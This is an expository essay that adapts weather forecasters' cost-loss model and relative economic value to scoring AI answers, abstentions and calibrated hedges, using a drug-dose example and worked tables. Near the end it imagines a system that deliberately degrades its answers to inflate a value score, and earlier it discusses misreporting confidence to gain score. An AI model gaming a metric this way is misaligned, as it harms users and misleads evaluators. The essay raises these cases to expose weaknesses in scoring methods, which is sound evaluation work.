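# Scoring AI answers, abstentions and hedges by users' cost-loss ratios

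## Answers, abstentions, hedges and the people who rely on them

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a factual question, decline to answer, or answer and add that the answer may be wrong. Anyone comparing these models has to decide how many points each kind of reply earns. Weather forecasters faced a similar problem long before AI developers did, because a warning of possible frost is worth a great deal to one farmer and nothing to another. One of their solutions was to value a forecast by how much it saves a particular user, who can pay a known cost to avoid a possible loss. The same method might be a principled way to score AI answers, if it can account for users with very different things to lose.

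Suppose three people ask a model for the highest safe dose of a drug for a child who weighs 20 kilograms. Each time, the model replies with a figure and a stated confidence of about 80%, and four in five such answers are correct. A novelist brainstorming a hospital scene can use the figure, since a wrong one would do her almost no harm. A pharmacology student making revision cards might lose a mark over it, and he has a textbook on the desk, so whether he should look the dose up depends on how much he cares about the mark. A clinician about to write the prescription should certainly look it up. If she is in a hurry and relies on the same reply the novelist used, she puts a child at risk.

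If the model had declined to answer, the novelist would have lost a useful detail and the clinician almost nothing, since she needed the reference book anyway. So no fixed ranking of "doubtful answer" against "no answer" suits all three. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without putting numbers on the differences.

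Writers on AI evaluation usually illustrate differences in stakes by changing the question. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, contrast a slip in a practice algebra problem with a wrong medication dose, and they attach a separate error cost to each of 15,000 test questions. But in the earlier dose example, the question stays the same and only the person changes, so any single cost attached to the question will be wrong for at least two of the three people. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, come closer to this case by representing users with different risk thresholds, meaning the confidence an answer must reach before a given user would accept it.

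### Abstention and hedge

An *abstention* is a reply that gives no answer, such as "I don't know". A model that abstains on 20 of 100 questions has a *coverage* of 80%. A *hedge* is an answer that also expresses doubt, in numbers or words, such as "300 milligrams, but I'm only 80% sure".

The research literature often does not clearly separate hedges from abstentions. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer, but it places expressions of uncertainty on the same spectrum and calls a reply that both declines and guesses a "partial abstention". *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they cannot properly answer, uses a second language model as judge, and the judge's instructions list "high uncertainty" among the signs of an abstention. A correct dose with enough caveats can therefore count the same as "I don't know". That may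 be acceptable for the clinician, who will check either way, but it makes no sense for the novelist, who gets her figure from the hedged answer and nothing from the abstention.

A single abstention rate can hide whether the abstaining replies also attempt an answer. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), the judge records the two separately. The researchers pushed five models toward abstaining by steering their internal activity. In four of the models, nearly all the resulting abstentions contained no answer. The fifth, Qwen 3.5, abstained on 88% of questions, but this included 60% of questions where it also attempted an answer and only 28% where it just abstained. Of the 180 mixed replies, 173 rejected a premise of the question rather than hedging. Neither "abstention" nor "hedge" describes such a reply well. It tells the user something, and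 when a question has no proper answer, Lei and colleagues give it the same credit as a correct answer to other questions.

Soft wording alone does not make an answer a hedge. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT what "PGGB" stands for, it replied that the letters can mean different things depending on context and wrongly offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. The cautious phrases were about how people use acronyms and did not warn the reader that the expansion might be made up.

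*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested a model on medical questions altered so that information was missing. Human annotators judged abstaining appropriate in 78% of the cases they labeled, but the model abstained in only 13% of the cases where they wanted it to. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71% of the time. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model rarely abstains without need. That seems generous, because if both figures come from the same mix of cases, a model that abstained at random would have been right about 78% of the time.

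### Stated confidence, calibration and discrimination

*Stated confidence*, written *q*, is the probability a system reports that its answer is correct. In the dose example, *q* is 0.8. Stated confidence may differ from *p*, the true probability that the answer is correct, which nobody observes directly. A grader sees only *Z*, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. One wrong answer does not show that 80% was a bad estimate, so judging stated confidence requires many answers, which can be checked for two different things.

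*Calibration* means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. Kalai and colleagues, following the statistician Philip Dawid, explain it with weather forecasts. It should rain on about 30% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

*Discrimination* is the ability of a confidence score to separate correct answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 90% to its correct answers and 40% to its wrong ones discriminates well. Neither calibration nor discrimination guarantees the other. A model that assigns 80% to each of 100 answers and gets 80 right has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so the clinician learns that 20 answers are wrong but not which ones. A model that assigns 95% to 50 correct answers and 94% to 50 wrong ones separates them perfectly, but a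 user who takes the numbers at face value will trust all 100 answers.

Models have generally done poorly on measures of both calibration and discrimination, though results vary. Wu and colleagues asked twelve models to give an answer and a confidence together. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the average gap between stated confidence and the share correct ranged from 49 to 84 percentage points. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the large models had almost no gap. A model's calibration therefore depends on the kind of question, and good calibration on exam questions is little evidence of good calibration on obscure facts. On discrimination, *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* reports that GPT-4o, the most accurate model in that study, had a gap of at most 5.4% between its confidence in correct and in incorrect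 answers. GPT-4o is now an old model, so this result is more useful as an example of weak discrimination than as a measure of the best systems. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared models with people directly and found their confidence judgments about equally accurate, with overconfidence common in both.

### Two senses of "hedging"

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports that 88% of the models' gravest errors came with high stated confidence, and contrasts this with human clinicians, who "typically express hedging or uncertainty" over complex cases. Most writers on AI use "hedging" in this sense, which is close to the ordinary one of declining to commit oneself.

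Weather forecasters use "hedging" in a technical sense that is nearly the reverse. This sense goes back to a 1967 note by Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein. Jolliffe (2008), in *The impenetrable hedge*, gives the standard definition, which is that hedging occurs whenever a forecaster's judgment and forecast differ. Wilson and Ebert, in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*, give the example of a forecaster who believes an event has a 50% chance but forecasts 20% in the hope of a better verification score.

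A forecaster can sometimes improve her expected score by misreporting what she believes. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. Jolliffe and Stephenson call this the linear score in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. If a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance and reports 70%, she expects a penalty of 0.3 on seven such days out of ten and 0.7 on the other three, an average of 0.42. If she reports 100%, she expects no penalty on seven days and a penalty of 1 on three, an average of 0.30. Reporting 100% is hedging in Murphy and Epstein's sense, because her forecast differs from her belief, although in ordinary usage hedging means expressing doubt.

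Wilson and Ebert go further and say that a forecaster who may only answer yes or no hedges nearly every time, because tomorrow's weather is almost never certain. The same is true of a language model on a test that gives no credit for doubt. If the model states its best guess as fact when the guess has a 30% chance of being right, a meteorologist could call that hedging, because the answer doesn't match the model's belief, while a radiologist would complain that the model had failed to hedge, because it expressed no doubt. Here, *hedge* always means an answer with expressed doubt, and *strategic misreporting* means reporting something other than one's belief to get a better score.

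*Playing the score*, by Jolliffe, quotes two positions that Murphy and Epstein discussed together. One is that a meteorologist's probabilities should express true beliefs. The other, from a panel discussion reported in 1952, is that a meteorologist whose work is scored can and should be expected to misreport to get the best possible score. Jolliffe finds both plausible. They stop conflicting when the score is one that forecasters can't expect to gain on by misreporting, and the test's designers are responsible for choosing such a score.

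### Consistency, quality and value

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three meanings of "good". *Consistency*, or honest reporting, is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment. *Quality* is the match between forecasts and what then happened, and includes calibration (which forecasters call "reliability") and discrimination. *Value* is the economic or other benefit people gain by using the forecast to make decisions.

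Consistency is the only one of these that forecasters fully control, and outsiders can hardly check it, as Brooks and Doswell (1996) observe in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*. They could not assess it in their own study of temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City because they had no access to the forecasters' judgments. With a language model, researchers can sometimes read the probabilities it assigns to words, or ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. But Wu and colleagues note that such measures often give inconsistent results, so it is unsettled which of them, if any, should count as the model's belief.

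A forecast's quality can easily differ from its value to users. The online guide *Forecast verification* gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, a forecast of high quality but little use to anyone. It also describes a computer model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. The model's forecast fails most standard measures, but a forecaster writing a public bulletin may still find it very valuable. Brooks and Doswell compare ten forecasts that are each one degree off with nine perfect forecasts and one that is ten degrees off. The average error is the same, but they expect that the ten small misses would serve most users better.

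Language models with equal accuracy can also do unequal harm under one plausible set of costs. In tests by Lei and colleagues, Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 each answered about 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but they scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weighs errors by their consequences. Part of the difference comes from how they handled a second set of questions, which they should have refused. The consequences are severity ratings by AI judges, checked against human annotations on selected questions, rather than losses that users suffered. The scores therefore fall short of measuring value in Murphy's sense.

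Murphy argued that consistency directly affects both quality and value, and that improving one aspect of quality need not raise value. In a passage Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, he called leaving uncertainty out of forecasts "an extreme form of inconsistency" that generally does the greatest possible damage to quality and value. The dose example suggests a qualification about value. If the reply left out "80% sure", the novelist would lose nothing, because she would have used the figure anyway. The omission harms users who would have acted differently had they known of the doubt, and the number of such users depends on who is asking.

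Four ways of scoring an AI's replies treat answers, abstentions and hedges differently. The first measures the replies' value to each user. Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* explains, for weather, that a user does best to take protective action whenever the probability of the bad event exceeds her *cost-loss ratio*, the cost of protecting herself divided by the loss she would otherwise suffer. The second, accuracy, is the share of questions answered correctly. It rewards guessing because an abstention scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. The third, a stated error penalty, deducts the same announced amount for every wrong answer and nothing for an abstention, whoever is asking. The fourth, a proper scoring rule, grades the stated confidence so that a system can expect its best score by reporting its actual confidence.

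## How weather forecasters value a forecast for each user

The idea of valuing a forecast by what it saves one user is about a century old. David Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström. In the United States in the 1950s, J. C. Thompson and Glenn Brier derived the rule for when a user should act on a forecast. Allan Murphy used the rule in 1977 to compare different kinds of forecast, and around 2000 Richardson and Daniel Wilks showed how to plot a forecast's value to every possible user on one graph.

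### When to protect

Suppose a local council decides each winter evening whether to grit its roads. Gritting costs C whether or not ice forms. If ice forms on untreated roads, the accidents and delays cost L.

| | Ice forms | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| Grit the roads | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

Let *x* be the probability of ice. Gritting always costs C, while doing nothing costs L if there is ice, or *x*L on average. Gritting is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than *x*L, or equivalently when *x* is greater than the cost-loss ratio, *r* = C/L. If gritting costs £1,000 and an icy night on untreated roads costs £8,000, *r* is 0.125, and the council should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 12.5%. It should grit at a 20% chance, for example, even though the grit will be wasted on four out of five such nights.

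A forecast can be good for a user even when the forecaster feels he failed. Grumm's *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems for Decision Support Activities* describes a night in December 2008 when the forecast for central Pennsylvania called for three to five inches of snow. That much snow could have forced one institution to close, at a cost of more than $1 million, but it could protect itself by paying $3,000 to $4,000 in overtime. Only about an inch fell, and the forecaster felt he had failed. Grumm thinks the forecast was a good one for this user. He puts the chance of more than three inches at about 40%, so the expected loss without protection was around $400,000, about a hundred times the cost of the overtime.

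The 40% is the chance if everything fell as snow. Rain and freezing rain were also possible, so the real chance was probably lower. This hardly affects the decision, because with a ratio of 0.004 the institution should pay the overtime whenever the chance of heavy snow is above 1 in 250. The National Weather Service generally issues a snow watch at a probability of about 50% and expects its warnings to come true about 80% of the time, so a user like this one should act long before either appears. A ski resort might have turned off its snow machines because of the same forecast and regretted it.

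But the forecast may have helped less than Grumm suggests. An institution with such a low cost-loss ratio should have crews ready on any night when heavy snow is a serious possibility. The forecast helped only if the institution would otherwise have sent them home.

### Relative economic value

A fair measure of value therefore has to start from what the user would do without a forecast. Suppose she knows only *o*, the share of occasions on which the event happens. Always protecting costs her C each time, and never protecting costs her *o*L on average. She picks the cheaper policy, so her average expense is min(C, *o*L). With perfect forecasts she would protect only when the event was coming, which would still cost her *o*C on average.

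Real forecasts usually fall between these limits. Two numbers describe a yes/no forecast for this purpose. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of events that the forecaster predicted. The *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of non-events for which the forecaster wrongly predicted the event. A user who protects whenever the forecast is "yes" pays C on all the hits and false alarms, and L on all the misses:

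Expense = [H*o* + F(1 − *o*)]C + (1 − H)*o*L

*Relative economic value*, V, compares what she saves with the most she could save:

V = (expense without forecasts − expense with these forecasts) / (expense without forecasts − expense with perfect forecasts)

V is 1 when the forecasts are as useful to her as perfect ones, 0 when they are no more useful than knowing how often the event happens, and negative when she would do better to ignore them.

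Suppose ice forms on 20 of 100 nights. The forecaster predicts 18 of the 20 and raises 8 false alarms on the other 80 nights, so H is 0.9 and F is 0.1. The table gives the average expense per night, in units of L, for five users of these forecasts.

| Cost-loss ratio | Without forecasts | Perfect forecasts | These forecasts | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 (always protect) | 0.004 | 0.025 | −0.33 |
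| 0.125 | 0.125 (always protect) | 0.025 | 0.053 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 (either policy) | 0.040 | 0.072 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 (never protect) | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.200 (never protect) | 0.160 | 0.228 | −0.70 |

The forecast is right on 90 nights out of 100, but the users with the lowest and highest cost-loss ratios lose money by following it. Ice forms on 2 of the 74 nights with a "no" forecast, or 2.7%, which is above the first user's ratio of 0.02, so she should protect even on those nights. On the 26 nights with a "yes" forecast, ice forms 69% of the time, which is too seldom to justify protecting for the user with a ratio of 0.8. Only users with ratios between 0.027 and 0.69 benefit from following this forecast.

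The highest value in the table is at a ratio of 0.2, which is also how often ice forms. This is true of any yes/no forecast that does better than chance. Let *k* stand for *o*(1 − *r*) / [*r*(1 − *o*)], which gets smaller as *r* increases and equals 1 when *r* = *o*. Putting the three expenses into the definition of V and simplifying gives:

V = (1 − F) − (1 − H)*k*, when *r* is at most *o*

V = H − F/*k*, when *r* is at least *o*

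As *r* increases, the first expression rises and the second falls. They meet at *r* = *o*, where both equal H − F, or 0.8 in the example. Richardson explains in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* that always protecting and never protecting cost a user at this point the same. Knowing how often ice forms doesn't help her choose, so she has the most to gain from a forecast.

Forecasters had long used H − F as a measure of skill, under several names. The derivation gives it a practical meaning, but only users whose cost-loss ratio is at the peak of the value curve get the full value. Wilks (2001), in *A skill score based on economic value for probability forecasts*, proposed showing the whole curve of value against cost-loss ratio, and found that any single score computed from the curve can depend heavily on the ratios users are assumed to have.

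### Why probabilities suit more users

Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, imagine two farmers in an area where frost occurs on 20% of nights. One has a very valuable crop and a cost-loss ratio of 0.05, and the other has little to lose and a ratio of 0.9. A yes/no frost forecast of ordinary quality is no use to either. If frost follows 10% of the "no" forecasts, the first farmer still has to protect the crop every night, and frost doesn't follow "yes" forecasts often enough for the second to protect at all. If the forecaster gives probabilities, the first can save money by not protecting on nights when the chance of frost is below 5%, and the second can protect on the few nights when it is above 90%.

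Murphy showed in 1977 that calibrated probabilities are worth at least as much to every user as a yes/no forecast or knowledge of how often the event happens.

We can prove this by grouping the nights by forecast probability. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the event happens on a share *x* of the nights given probability *x*. In units of L, protecting on these nights costs *r* per night and not protecting costs *x* on average. A user who follows the rule pays whichever is smaller. Someone with no forecast has to take the same action every night of the winter, so in this group she pays either *r* or *x* and can't pay less than the user who follows the rule. The same is true of someone with a yes/no forecast made by cutting the probabilities at a fixed level, such as 50%, because she gets the same forecast on every night in the group. This holds for every group, so it holds for the whole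 winter.

The argument depends on the yes/no forecast coming from the same probabilities, because one from a better weather model could still be worth more to some users. The probabilities also have to be calibrated. Raw ones often are not, but forecasters can usually correct them using past results. If an event has happened only 40% of the times that half of a model's runs predicted it, Zhu and colleagues would relabel that forecast as 40%. CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, a short guide from an Australian weather research center, warns that a threshold chosen from past forecasts may work less well on new ones, especially when the past sample is small or conditions change.

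In *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, written for NASA, Thompson (1972) used more than 50,000 American forecasts to compare what users gain from probabilities with what they would gain from better forecasting. Thompson found that users with very low or very high cost-loss ratios would gain more from having the uncertainty stated than from all possible scientific progress. In one example, based on 915 forecasts of rain or snow in Seattle made 36 hours ahead, a user with a ratio of 0.1 would save 9.4% of L per forecast by switching from yes/no forecasts to probabilities. Switching from probabilities to perfect forecasts would save her another 6.8%. A user with a ratio of 0.5 would save nothing with probabilities and 12% with perfect forecasts.

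However, Thompson's comparison overstates the value of the probabilities. It assumes that someone who gets a yes/no forecast will protect only when rain is more likely than not, even if her cost-loss ratio is 0.1. According to the counts in the report, that policy would cost her nearly 20% of L per forecast. Using the probabilities would cost about 10%, but so would protecting every time without looking at a forecast. Relative economic value instead compares a forecast with the cheapest thing a user can do without one. By that measure, Seattle's probabilities would be worth about zero to her.

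### Ensembles against single forecasts

Weather centers get much of their probability information from an *ensemble*, a set of runs of the same model from slightly different starting conditions. If 10 runs out of 50 produce rain, the raw probability of rain is 20%. Running a model many times takes a lot of computing power, which a center could instead use for a single, more detailed forecast. Relative economic value became a way to compare the ensemble with the single forecast.

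At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Richardson compared a single run with the full ensemble for the winter of 2001–02. The forecasts were for more than 1 millimeter of precipitation in a day, five days ahead, across the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. The single run gave users with cost-loss ratios near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but gave nothing to those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble was worth more to every user, but only if each user chose the probability at which to act. When Richardson set one probability for everyone, whether 20%, 50% or 80%, it served only some users.

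Low ratios matter because many real users seem to have them. Richardson lists ratios from earlier studies that are all below 0.2: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads. A single run wouldn't necessarily be useless to all these users, because they face different weather events and the range of users a forecast helps depends on how common the event is. Still, a yes/no forecast tends to fail people whose losses are large compared with the cost of protection, and they are the most likely to look for a forecast.

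Later comparisons at the same center gave the same result. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, compared the ensemble with ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast in predicting days with more than 5 millimeters of rain in Europe in the summer of 2014. At four and six days ahead, the ensemble had more value at every cost-loss ratio, while the high-resolution forecast had no value for users with the lowest or highest ratios. For the winter of 2021–22, Richardson compared a 50-member ensemble with a single run in predicting unusually warm air seven days ahead. The ensemble again gave more value to a wider range of users.

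At the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), Zhu and colleagues compared 14 runs of a coarse model with one run of a model with finer horizontal resolution. Each option took roughly ten times as much computing as a single coarse run. The forecasts covered April to June 1999 and predicted the height of a pressure level in the middle of the atmosphere. The researchers divided the possible heights into ten equally likely ranges and treated each range as an event, so each event had a frequency of 10%.

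One day ahead, the ensemble was better for most users, but the single forecasts were better for those with cost-loss ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5. This does not contradict Murphy's result, because the single forecasts did not come from the ensemble's probabilities. Three days ahead, nearly every user did better with the ensemble, and five days ahead, every user did. On a summary score closely related to economic value, a four-day ensemble forecast did as well as a two-day single forecast. The test somewhat favored the single forecasts, because the researchers calibrated them on the same months they used for testing but calibrated the ensemble on data from February.

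Even so, part of the ensemble's advantage comes from the form of the forecast rather than better information about the weather. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, a single run gives the user only one possible threshold, compared with 14 from a 14-run ensemble. A forecaster could attach probabilities to a single run based on the size of its past errors, which would narrow the gap but apparently not close it. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which ECMWF's ensemble beat single forecasts with added probabilities at lead times of about three days or more, and Palmer and Richardson report that it was still ahead in 2014. This is probably because an ensemble can show which days are harder to predict, which can't be learned from a record of average errors.

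Ensembles are poor at distinguishing between very small probabilities. With 14 runs, the weakest possible warning is that at least one run predicts the event. A user with a very low cost-loss ratio needs to know whether the chance is 1% or 5%, and Zhu and colleagues found that the ensemble had slightly negative value for such users. In Richardson's simulation of an event that occurs 5% of the time, increasing an ensemble from 10 runs to 50 helped users in general, while going beyond 50 mainly helped those with low ratios.

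### Simplifications and replies

The basic model assumes that protection works completely, that the user cares only about her average expense, and that she has only two possible actions. Forecasters knew early on that real decisions are more complicated, and some of their responses to this problem are stronger than others.

The best of these replies is the one on incomplete protection. Zhu and colleagues divide L into a part that protection prevents and a part that the user loses whenever the event happens, protected or not. The second part cancels out when she compares protecting with not protecting, so the rule and the formula for V stay the same, except that *r* is now the cost of protection divided by the loss it can prevent. If gritting prevents only half the damage from ice, the council's ratio doubles from 0.125 to 0.25, so the council should grit less often.

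Average expense is a poor guide for someone who could go bankrupt after two bad nights. Thompson expected most users with limited money to protect at lower probabilities than the rule recommends. In a second analysis of the Seattle forecasts, a cautious user with a ratio of 0.4 protects once the forecast probability reaches 25%. For such users, Richardson replaces money with *utility*, a number for how good or bad each outcome is to the person concerned. The best outcome, no event and no expense, gets 1, and the worst, an unprotected loss, gets 0. To find the utility of paying C, one asks the user at what probability of loss she would be indifferent between paying and taking the risk. If she says 25%, her threshold is 25% and paying C has a utility of 0.75. The formula for V still works with this threshold in place of C/L, but the result is no longer a share of money saved.

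Utility also helps when the consequences have no price. Palmer and Richardson count human suffering as part of L in disaster relief, though they accept that somebody has to give it a number. Zhu and colleagues say that dollar amounts cannot capture loss of life. Richardson says that people who have never worked out their costs still know whether a missed event or a false alarm would be worse for them. That is enough to tell a user whether to act early or late, but not what a forecast is worth to her, because in the road example the same forecast had a value of −0.33 at a ratio of 0.02 and 0.73 at a ratio of 0.125.

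A user with more than two possible actions can still choose the one with the lowest expected expense, but a single cost-loss ratio no longer describes her decision. Thompson applied this approach to aircraft operations at a major airport, using five categories of cloud height and visibility and a separate expense for each combination of forecast and actual weather. The possible gains from better forecasts were slightly smaller than in the two-action model, so that model was a tolerable approximation for these short-range forecasts. We can't conclude from one airport that the same is true for other decisions.

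All these calculations give a forecast's potential value to a user who knows her threshold and acts on it, and real users may do neither. For forecasts of unusually warm air over Europe in early 1998, Richardson calculated that a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 would get 40% of the value of perfect forecasts if she acted whenever the probability reached 10%, but none if she waited until the event was more likely than not.

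## Applying the cost-loss model to an AI's answers

Someone with an answer from a language model is in much the same position as the council with its forecast of ice. The answer may be wrong, and making sure takes time or money. In the cost-loss model, the bad event is that the answer is wrong. Protecting means checking the answer or getting it elsewhere, at a cost C. Relying on a wrong answer causes a loss L.

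| | Answer wrong | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Check it or ask elsewhere | C | C |
| Rely on it | L | 0 |

If the answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected loss from relying on it is (1 − *p*)L. This is less than the cost of checking, C, when *p* is greater than 1 − C/L. The user's *confidence threshold* is therefore *t* = 1 − *r*, where *r* = C/L is her cost-loss ratio.

Suppose that in the dose example, looking the figure up is 60% as bad as getting it wrong for the novelist, 20% as bad for the student and 2% as bad for the clinician. Their thresholds are 40%, 80% and 98%. An answer with an 80% chance of being correct is good enough for the novelist but much too uncertain for the clinician. The student is exactly at his threshold, so on average it makes no difference whether he checks the textbook.

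These ratios are invented, but a clinician's could easily be that low. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, estimate what a wrong diagnosis costs a doctor in malpractice payouts. They assume an average payout of $500,000, one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, one error per 100 diagnoses, and that two thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error. Each error then costs about $333. If checking takes two minutes of a doctor's time at $120 an hour, C is $4, *r* is 0.012 and the threshold is 98.8%. The payouts leave out most of the harm to patients, so the threshold should probably be higher.

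Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) make the closest existing use of the model in *Every pooling rule has its world*. They consider an organization that can either pay for a person to review an AI's answer or release the answer and risk a loss. It should order a review whenever the chance of a fault exceeds C/L. If that chance is 30%, a review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss but not when it costs 40%. This is the same rule as *p* > 1 − *r*, stated in terms of faults instead of correct answers.

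Other schemes also contain the rule. Lei and colleagues give a model 1 point for a correct answer, deduct *e* points for a wrong one, and deduct *a* points for refusing a question that has an answer. They show that the model should answer when *p* is at least (*e* − *a*)/(1 + *e*). Compared with a correct answer, a refusal loses 1 + *a* points and a wrong answer loses 1 + *e*. Using these two amounts as C and L gives *r* = (1 + *a*)/(1 + *e*), so 1 − *r* equals their threshold. With *a* = 2, the value they mainly use, and *e* = 20, the cost-loss ratio is 0.14 and the threshold is 86%. The same substitution works when alternatives to the AI differ in price, since only the differences between outcomes matter.

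### One hundred questions

Suppose a system answers 100 questions. Fifty of its answers have a 95% chance of being correct, 30 have a 70% chance and 20 have a 20% chance. On average, 27.5 of the answers are wrong: 2.5 in the first group, 9 in the second and 16 in the third.

The system could answer every question without expressing doubt, abstain when its confidence is below 50%, abstain when it is below 90%, or answer every question with a calibrated confidence. The table shows the average expense for 100 questions, in units of each user's own L. After an abstention, the user has to look the answer up, at an expense of C. Otherwise, each user minimizes their expense given what the system provides, which may mean looking everything up.

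| What the system gives | Novelist (*r* = 0.6) | Student (*r* = 0.2) | Clinician (*r* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 20 | 2 |
| Bare answers | 27.5 | 20 | 2 |
| Answers, abstaining below 50% | 23.5 | 15.5 | 2 |
| Answers, abstaining below 90% | 32.5 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Answers with calibrated confidence | 23.5 | 12.5 | 2 |

With bare answers, a user can't tell the good ones from the bad, so has to treat them all alike. The novelist relies on all of them and suffers 27.5 losses. The student looks everything up, because that costs him 20.

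If the system abstains below 50%, it withholds the 20 worst answers. Looking these up costs the novelist 12, which is less than the 16 she would have lost by relying on them, and she loses another 11.5 to errors among the remaining 80. The system is now useful to the student as well, with the abstentions costing him 4 and the errors losing him 11.5.

Raising the system's threshold to 90% helps the student further, because looking up the middle 30 answers costs him 6, while relying on them would lose him 9. Looking up the same 30 answers costs the novelist 18, and her expense rises to 32.5, more than if the system had never abstained.

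A badly placed threshold does a user little harm on answers close to her own threshold, but it can do much more on answers far on the wrong side. When the system withholds an answer she should have relied on, she incurs a cost of *r* instead of 1 − *p*, a net loss of *p* − *t*. When it gives her an unmarked answer that she should have checked, and she relies on it, she loses *t* − *p*. With the 90% policy, the novelist loses 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 on each of 30 answers, or 9 in all. With the 50% policy, the student loses 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 on each of the same answers, or 3 in all.

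A system given each user's threshold could avoid these losses by abstaining whenever its confidence fell below that threshold. The 50% policy happens to match the novelist's threshold and the 90% policy the student's, but no single policy can match both. If the system reports a calibrated confidence with each answer, each user can apply her own threshold without telling the system anything about herself.

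A calibrated hedge never costs an ideal user more than a bare answer or an abstention. Murphy's 1977 argument about weather probabilities covers bare answers and extends easily to abstentions. For a user who sees the confidence *p*, the average cost per answer is *r* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller, while an abstention always costs *r*. The argument assumes that the answers themselves stay the same and that the user understands the number and acts on it, which real users may not do.

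The clinician gains nothing from any of these policies, because even the best group of answers is wrong 5% of the time and she needs an error rate below 2%. She would benefit from finer confidence estimates. Suppose the system could separate those 50 answers into 40 with a 99.5% chance of being correct and ten with a 77% chance. She could then rely on the 40, and her expense would fall from 2 to 1.4, even though the answers would be the same. Users with low cost-loss ratios had a similar problem with weather ensembles, which distinguish poorly between a 1% and a 5% chance.

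Simulations by Tammet and colleagues show that a test at one threshold can miss the harm done by wrong probabilities. In one set-up, two sources used independent evidence to estimate the chance that an answer was faulty. Multiplying the sources' odds gives the true probability in this case, but averaging their estimates does not. When a review cost half the loss, both methods led to the same decisions. When it cost a fifth of the loss, averaging led to needless expense. Using the true probability gave the lowest expense at all five cost-loss ratios they tried, as the argument above implies.

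### The error rate depends on the system

The analogy with weather, which has held up well so far, fails when we use relative economic value to compare systems. Forecasters still use that measure, including for AI weather models. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares an AI ensemble with a single forecast by how much more value the ensemble gives users when predicting unusually high or low conditions. The comparison is fair because these conditions are equally common whichever model makes the forecast.

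No published work appears to have applied relative economic value by name to a language model's answers, so the translation here is new. The event is a wrong answer, and its frequency, *o*, is the system's error rate. A user "without forecasts" knows this error rate but has no confidences, so she must rely on all the answers or none. A user with "perfect forecasts" knows exactly which answers are wrong and looks up only those, at a cost of *o*C per question. For the novelist using the first system with calibrated confidences, the expense would be 27.5 without forecasts and 16.5 with perfect forecasts. Her actual expense is 23.5, so the relative economic value is 4/11, or 0.36. For the student it is 0.52.

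Suppose a second system gets 90 of the same 100 questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 90%. It is calibrated but has no discrimination. Its confidences give users no information beyond its error rate, so its relative economic value is zero for everyone. But the novelist and the student should both choose it over the first system, because each can rely on all its answers at an expense of 10. With the first system, the expense is 23.5 for the novelist and 12.5 for the student.

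The reason is that relative economic value compares a user who has a system's answers and confidences with a user who has only its answers. A more accurate system makes the second user better off, which leaves less for the confidences to add. An AI developer can reduce the number of wrong answers, whereas a weather forecaster can't make frost less common. Even with perfect forecasts, the council in the earlier example would still have to pay for gritting on icy nights, but users of an AI system that was always right would have no expense from wrong answers or from protecting against them.

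A system could raise its relative economic value by making its answers worse. Suppose the first system replaced its 50 less certain answers with deliberate mistakes and truthfully gave each a confidence of 0%. The novelist could no longer use the 30 answers that had a 70% chance of being correct, so her expense would rise from 23.5 to 32.5. But relying on every answer would now cost 52.5, and looking up exactly the wrong answers would cost 31.5. Because her expense would be close to the lower benchmark, the relative economic value would rise from 0.36 to 0.95, although she would be worse off.

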